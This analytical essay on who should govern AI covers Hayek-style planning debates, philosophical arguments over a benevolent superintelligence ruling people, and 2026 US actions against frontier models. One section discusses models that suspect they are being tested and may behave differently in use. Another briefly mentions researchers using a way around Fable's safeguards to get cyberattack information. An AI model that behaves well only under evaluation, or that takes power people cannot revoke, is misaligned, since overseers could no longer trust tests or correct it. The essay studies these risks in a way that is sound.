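Weyl's argument would be much weaker if an AI could collect the knowledge that human planners lack. According to Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI's ability to gather and store information upends Hayek's case against planning. Amodei reports a similar argument from Brynjolfsson, that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. But Amodei suspects that an economy is like a chaotic system, which people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way.

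In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the picture of AI behind this debate, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They class the models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, as ways of organising relations among people. A language model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from, though users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to collide with existing institutions in messy ways, and they see no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

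The connection with Hayek is plainer in an earlier essay of theirs, which the economist Brad DeLong quotes in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*. The essay describes markets and bureaucracies as systems that turn "the seething chaos of our collective knowledge into useful simplifications". Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without having put it into words. If an AI learns from prices, forms and published text, it learns from the simplifications and can't easily recover what they left out. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* likewise argues that the optimists blur the distinction between different kinds of knowledge.

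This is a good argument against an AI that works only from old records. But an AI planner could also talk to every villager in their own language and learn about a broken well the same day. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison also fits chatbots better than the AI agents that companies now assign to work alone on long tasks.

Asking people for information is also difficult because they tailor their answers to what they expect the planner to do. In Weyl's account of the Ukrainian famine, Stalin's circle decided that nationalists were falsifying reports of empty grain stores and often punished the people who sent warnings, so fewer warnings came. A more intelligent planner might detect more lies, but farmers will have a reason to lie as long as it can take their grain.

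A planner also doesn't need to know everything to be useful. Amodei's example is smallpox, which top-down campaigns eliminated. The knowledge objection therefore counts heavily against running a whole economy and much less against advising on disease control or interest rates. It also depends partly on what AI can do, so it may weaken as AI improves.

### Kind masters

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) makes an objection that would apply even to an AI that knew everything it needed to. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. An owner who lets a dog roam the house still dominates it,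 because the owner can shut the door at any time.

Sparrow considers several ways people might remain free under a benevolent AI. He argues that it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does. Power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing the government, and people who write about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. An AI that was certain never to want to harm people would still be able to, so they would still be at its mercy. Sparrow also doubts that designers could make harmful desires impossible. He adds that making the AI's idea of people's interests unchangeable would increase the danger if that idea turned out to differ from their own.

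Easterly relies on a similar conviction when he says that better food would not have made slaves better off. But few people value freedom above everything else. Someone dying of a disease that only the AI could cure might accept a kind master, and Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances perhaps we should.

Henrik Skaug Sætra had already argued the other side in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box". Given goals and constraints, the box makes policies that rigorous tests show to be much better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra argues that if politics is about finding the best policies for a society's values, and the box finds them, there is a case for using it. He then answers five objections: that people need political activity, that government without participation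 lacks legitimacy, that machines shouldn't make moral decisions, that no one could understand the box's reasoning, and that no one would be accountable for it. He replies that citizens would still debate society's basic values, and that more of them might join in if the machine handled the technical detail. He also argues that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that a human council or the AI's makers could answer for its decisions.

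Sætra doesn't really contradict Sparrow. His defence requires people to set the goals, supervise the system and keep a backup in case they want to scale it down. On Sparrow's assumptions, a superintelligence would escape these controls. Sætra also puts the loss of freedom outside the scope of his article. At most, he shows that an AI could make policy while people can still switch it off.

Even then, Sætra's division between values and policy is hard to maintain. Ugandans might agree that both forests and farms matter and still have to decide whose land to plant with trees. Sætra suggests that the AI's results could explain its decisions, but this is the arrangement Weyl warns about, in which no one corrects the system until a disaster happens.

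In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) responds to Sparrow. He argues that if we should not want any being to exist that could interfere with us at will, then we should not want God to exist, however good God might be. Many people would resist that conclusion, and Luck avoids it by denying that we should want complete freedom. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A friendly AI that could not act against human interests would let this happen, but one that was able to act against them would step in. Luck prefers the second AI and concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to dominate us for the right reasons.

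The example does show that stopping an atrocity can be worth some loss of freedom. But Luck's argument needs a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so, and he admits he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be one. Empires also claimed to dominate people for the right reasons. Luck partly guards against that comparison by declining to argue that adults are too immature to govern themselves, though he uses parents' power over children as an analogy.

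### Alignment by definition

A quick answer to Sparrow is that an AI that took away people's freedom would not be aligned. Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, sees this kind of answer as the problem with the whole idea of alignment. Borretti says that many people in the field plan to solve alignment, build a superintelligent AI, and let it take over the world for our benefit. When asked whether humans would then be powerless, they reply that an aligned AI would care about human agency, so powerlessness would be a failure of alignment. They can dismiss any other objection in the same way.

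Borretti compares this with a proposal to solve politics by finding the right totalitarian dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on forever. Borretti writes that people would laugh at that proposal but take it seriously when the dictator is an aligned AI, and concludes that we should suspect that the concept is incoherent and a product of motivated reasoning.

The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish incoherence. An engineer doesn't contradict herself by defining a safe bridge as one that stays up. She would go wrong only if she treated the definition as evidence that her own bridge was safe. Borretti also gives no names, and infers the shared plan partly from people's admiration for Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which kindly machines run everything. Amodei closes his essay by praising the Culture's values, but he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy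 by itself, and says people will have to fight for democracy.

A better reply to Borretti is that an aligned AI might protect human agency by declining to rule. Yudkowsky's 2004 message allows for this, and Weyl would recognise a friendly dictator by its declining to rule. This reply makes alignment less empty, because people could observe whether a system gave decisions back to them. Bales adds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems might seize vast power, it takes a separate argument to show that humans would lose theirs.

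But it also gives up most of the idea of benevolent AI rule. An AI doesn't rule people who can overrule it even when they are mistaken. If they can't overrule it, they depend on it to keep declining power, and Sparrow's objection applies again.

### Testing for benevolence

None of these writers draws on the growth evidence about autocrats, but it helps show what is new about judging an AI. A donor in 1975 could not judge a ruler such as Lee Kuan Yew precisely, because he had only one record, in one country, and luck had heavily affected it. Testers can copy an AI system and put it through the same situation thousands of times, or change one detail and see what difference it makes. If the system passes n independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate in such situations is below 3/n, which is 0.03 percent for 10,000 tests.

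The figure holds only if the AI behaves in use as it does under test, and a capable model might suspect that it is being tested. Such suspicion would make good behaviour weaker evidence, though it wouldn't show that the model would behave worse otherwise, since a person who suspects an inspection may be honest anyway. Suppose a model passed all 10,000 tests but in 96 percent of them considered that it might be under evaluation. If testers counted only the other 400, the limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.75 percent, and even that assumes that those 400 cases resemble real use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce the effect of suspicion, though it does reduce the effect of luck.

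Examining the system's internals might help, because this doesn't rely on how the system behaves when it detects signs of a test. Amodei hopes that researchers will be able to check a finished model for hidden biases in a way that is impossible with human judges, though he says only that a mature science of AI could "conceivably" provide this.

Copying is also risky, because copies of a flawed AI could make the same mistake in many countries at once, while a bad autocrat usually ruins only one. An AI ruler also need not die, whereas an autocrat's death sometimes helps a country, as Mao's did in China.

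Testers also cannot try out decisive power in advance, because power they could be sure of taking back would not be decisive. They could extend an AI's authority in small steps, with the controls and backups that Sætra requires, but good behaviour at each step would be evidence only of how the AI acts while people can still switch it off. Similarly, an autocrat's conduct before taking power is a poor guide to what he will do when nobody can remove him.

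## The case against leaving AI rules to experts, from 2023 to 2026

Officials, companies and outside testers already decide which AI systems the public may use. Expert-led AI governance leaves these decisions to technical specialists in companies, evaluation bodies or agencies. Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

### Technical deference

American politicians began looking for expert regulators in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing system for powerful models. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, wanted a new agency because "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". Mittelsteadt (2023) collected these and similar proposals in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, an essay for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Such proposals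 continued in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models with seats for specialists in AI safety and cybersecurity, but the governor vetoed it.

Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts that the government needs many more people with technical skills, but he objects to treating technologists as authorities on everything that AI affects. In 2020, for example, Congress ordered a study of a shared computing service for AI researchers and required all twelve leaders of the task force to be technical experts. They planned the service in detail in their 104-page report but wrote only two paragraphs on whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, which was the reason for the service. Mittelsteadt thinks it usually doesn't. His view is debatable, but an economist would probably have asked whether cost was a barrier.

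The Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg column, treats designing checks and balances for AI as a job for social and political scientists. The column cites the Covid pandemic as a warning. Public-health experts often had the dominant voice then, and the columnist thinks America kept its schools closed far too long.

Both pieces propose replacing a narrow group of experts with a broader one. Easterly would find this an odd remedy, since many of the technocrats he attacks are economists. Mittelsteadt does not mention Easterly, and his concern is what the experts know, not their right to decide.

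The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask who set its goals and by what authority. He wants rules that come from institutions people already recognise, reasons they can understand and a real chance to contest decisions. But Abiri defines legitimacy as what the governed believe, so a popular autocrat could have it, whereas Easterly cares whether people have the power to say no. Easterly's argument suggests asking of any arrangement who can refuse, who can see the reasons, and who can replace the people in charge.

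### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability as an aid. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

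Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had used it to get information on conducting a cyberattack. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, they turned to export controls. Their letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

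In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government feared that foreign military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models, and the CIA director compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

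The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

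Developers can officially still refuse to take part in the reviews, but commentators on both the left and the right doubt that they can in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both cite OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it had seen from that letter what could happen to a company that refused.

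Users had even less say. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those outside the United States cannot vote in American elections. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch".

The reasons are also hard to see. The White House finished its framework for reviewing models around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. These include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies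 which partners could have early access, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass. There seems to be less reason to keep companies and the public from knowing why a model is held back. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models are covered is still unclear.

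American voters can eventually replace the president, which Ethiopians under Meles could not do with their ruler. But they can't hold him responsible for decisions they never hear about. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election, denying it to the Democrats, and telling no one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, comes close to Easterly's argument when it warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first and later become a tool of authoritarian control. These abuses are hypothetical, but the present rules would make real ones hard to discover.

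Courts offer some protection. Critics argued in Just Security that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treated export-control law as a strained basis for the June letter. But a company whose newest product is off the market has good reason to settle rather than wait for a judge.

Political appointees negotiated the settlement, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that specialists overruled them, so it would be wrong to blame this episode on rule by experts. It better fits another part of Easterly's argument, that technical language can serve whoever holds power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that a government test for dangerous capabilities is a sound foundation for compulsory review. Review does need measurement, but a test of how well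 a model finds software flaws can't determine how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a tool that also helps defenders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Experts outside government can also examine frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

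METR's recent critical reports on Anthropic are the best evidence that independent experts can check a company's power instead of adding to it. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. Members of the public could not have discovered these problems themselves.

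But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern may be genuine, but the redactions leave readers little means of checking METR's conclusion.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can punish the bank, and legislators can change that authority's powers. The METR staff are in Anthropic's offices by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. Voters didn't appoint METR and can't replace it.

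### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

Amodei proposes making some of this compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

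David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules that should restrain it. Amodei had already mentioned this accusation in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first call for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had responded favourably to that call, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

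Sacks has a point about incentives. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A waiting period that applied equally to every company would tend to keep the leader in front, and large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and they could benefit the public even if they also benefit the company.

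Karpf's conclusion differs from Sacks's and is closer to Easterly's position. He thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he also objects to entrusting so much power to Amodei. Rejecting Amodei's plan would still leave officials with power over AI, because the administration that Sacks advises already influences which models come out and when, even without a statute. The public can't rely on voluntary restraint either. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but no one outside the company can make it do so again.

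By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

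Any of these would probably be easier to hold to account than the present framework, since Congress debates and publishes its laws and a later Congress can repeal them. But the new regulator would belong to the same department that imposed the June controls. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

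The liability rule comes closest to the rights Easterly has in mind, because injured people could sue instead of having to persuade an agency to act. It would do less about a disaster that caused more damage than any company could pay for, or about harm that no one could trace to a particular model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the pace METR describes.

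### Consent and the people outside the room

Under Schiff's bill, companies could not refuse review, but this is hardly comparable to what happened to the farmers in Mubende, who lost their homes and crops. A developer waiting for approval loses sales in a business it chose to enter. Easterly wants rights to protect people from those who have power over them, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has a good deal of power itself.

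Easterly's argument from consent can also support regulation. People who have never used a chatbot could lose access to a hospital because a hacker used one to break into its computers, and nobody asked them whether they accepted that risk. If it is wrong to impose a forestry project on farmers without their consent, a company should also have to justify imposing a danger on strangers.

But regulators can't require everyone's consent, because one objector could then stop every new model, just as one landowner could stop a road. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have accepted the risk to get a new medicine sooner. Someone has to decide on everyone's behalf, so it matters whether people can see the reasons for a decision and replace those who made it.

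*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a United Nations report which found that seven rich countries were party to all the prominent international AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. The essay adds that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. An American agency that blocked a model might protect these people or hold them back, but it wouldn't be accountable to them.

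Consent also can't replace expertise. A vote would not have settled whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, because that is a question of fact. The June episode suffered from too little open expertise. Competent testers might have answered the question, and if they had published their findings, officials would have had less room for arbitrary decisions.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that use AI, shows that an expert agency can be accountable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six models of AI governance on criteria from political theory and gives the agency the top mark for accountability because it publishes summaries of its decisions, must answer to Congress and can recall products. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, although none used generative AI, the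 technology behind chatbots.

Across the six cases, Rost found that giving people reasons they could accept and letting them contest decisions were most consistently under strain. Mechanisms for correcting AI systems depended more on how well institutions were designed. Rost alone rated the cases and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. One case is a simple program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Defendants can't see the reasons for its predictions because its workings are a trade secret. Technical difficulty has little to do with it, since a statistician could understand the program.

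### Asking the public

Some companies have asked ordinary people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across different groups of opinion, and turned them into principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

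Huang, Siddarth and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The experiment's participants had much less power than voters do, because Anthropic set the question and was free to ignore the answers. Keeping only statements with broad support also left out some of the most important disagreements. Participants were divided, for example, over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, which is much the same issue that divides Easterly from the defenders of benevolent autocrats.

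Other people may find it hard to take part. In a chapter that Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharoff argues that public deliberation often favours those who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. Weyl made a similar complaint about the channels experts use to consult the public. Voting on short statements may help, but someone still has to write the statements.

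Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec, the public description of the behaviour it wants. Both companies decided which suggestions to accept. Abiri sees the same limit in the court-like appeals that social media companies have set up. Fair procedures can improve how a company uses its power, but they don't justify that power. The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises were also about how a chatbot should behave, and neither let the public decide whether a company should build or release a model.
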